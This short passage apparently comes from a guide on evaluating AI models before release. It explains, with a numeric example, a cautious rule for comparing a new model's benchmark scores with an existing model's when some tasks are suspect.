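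The developer should therefore decide in advance which result will count. Suppose a new model scores 52% on all the tasks and the best existing model scores 55%, but without the suspect tasks the scores are 56% and 54%. A cautious rule would compare the new model's higher score (56%) with the existing model's lower one (54%), so the developer could not claim that the new model adds no risk. This rule would sometimes delay a harmless release, and would do so more often as the number of suspect tasks grew.
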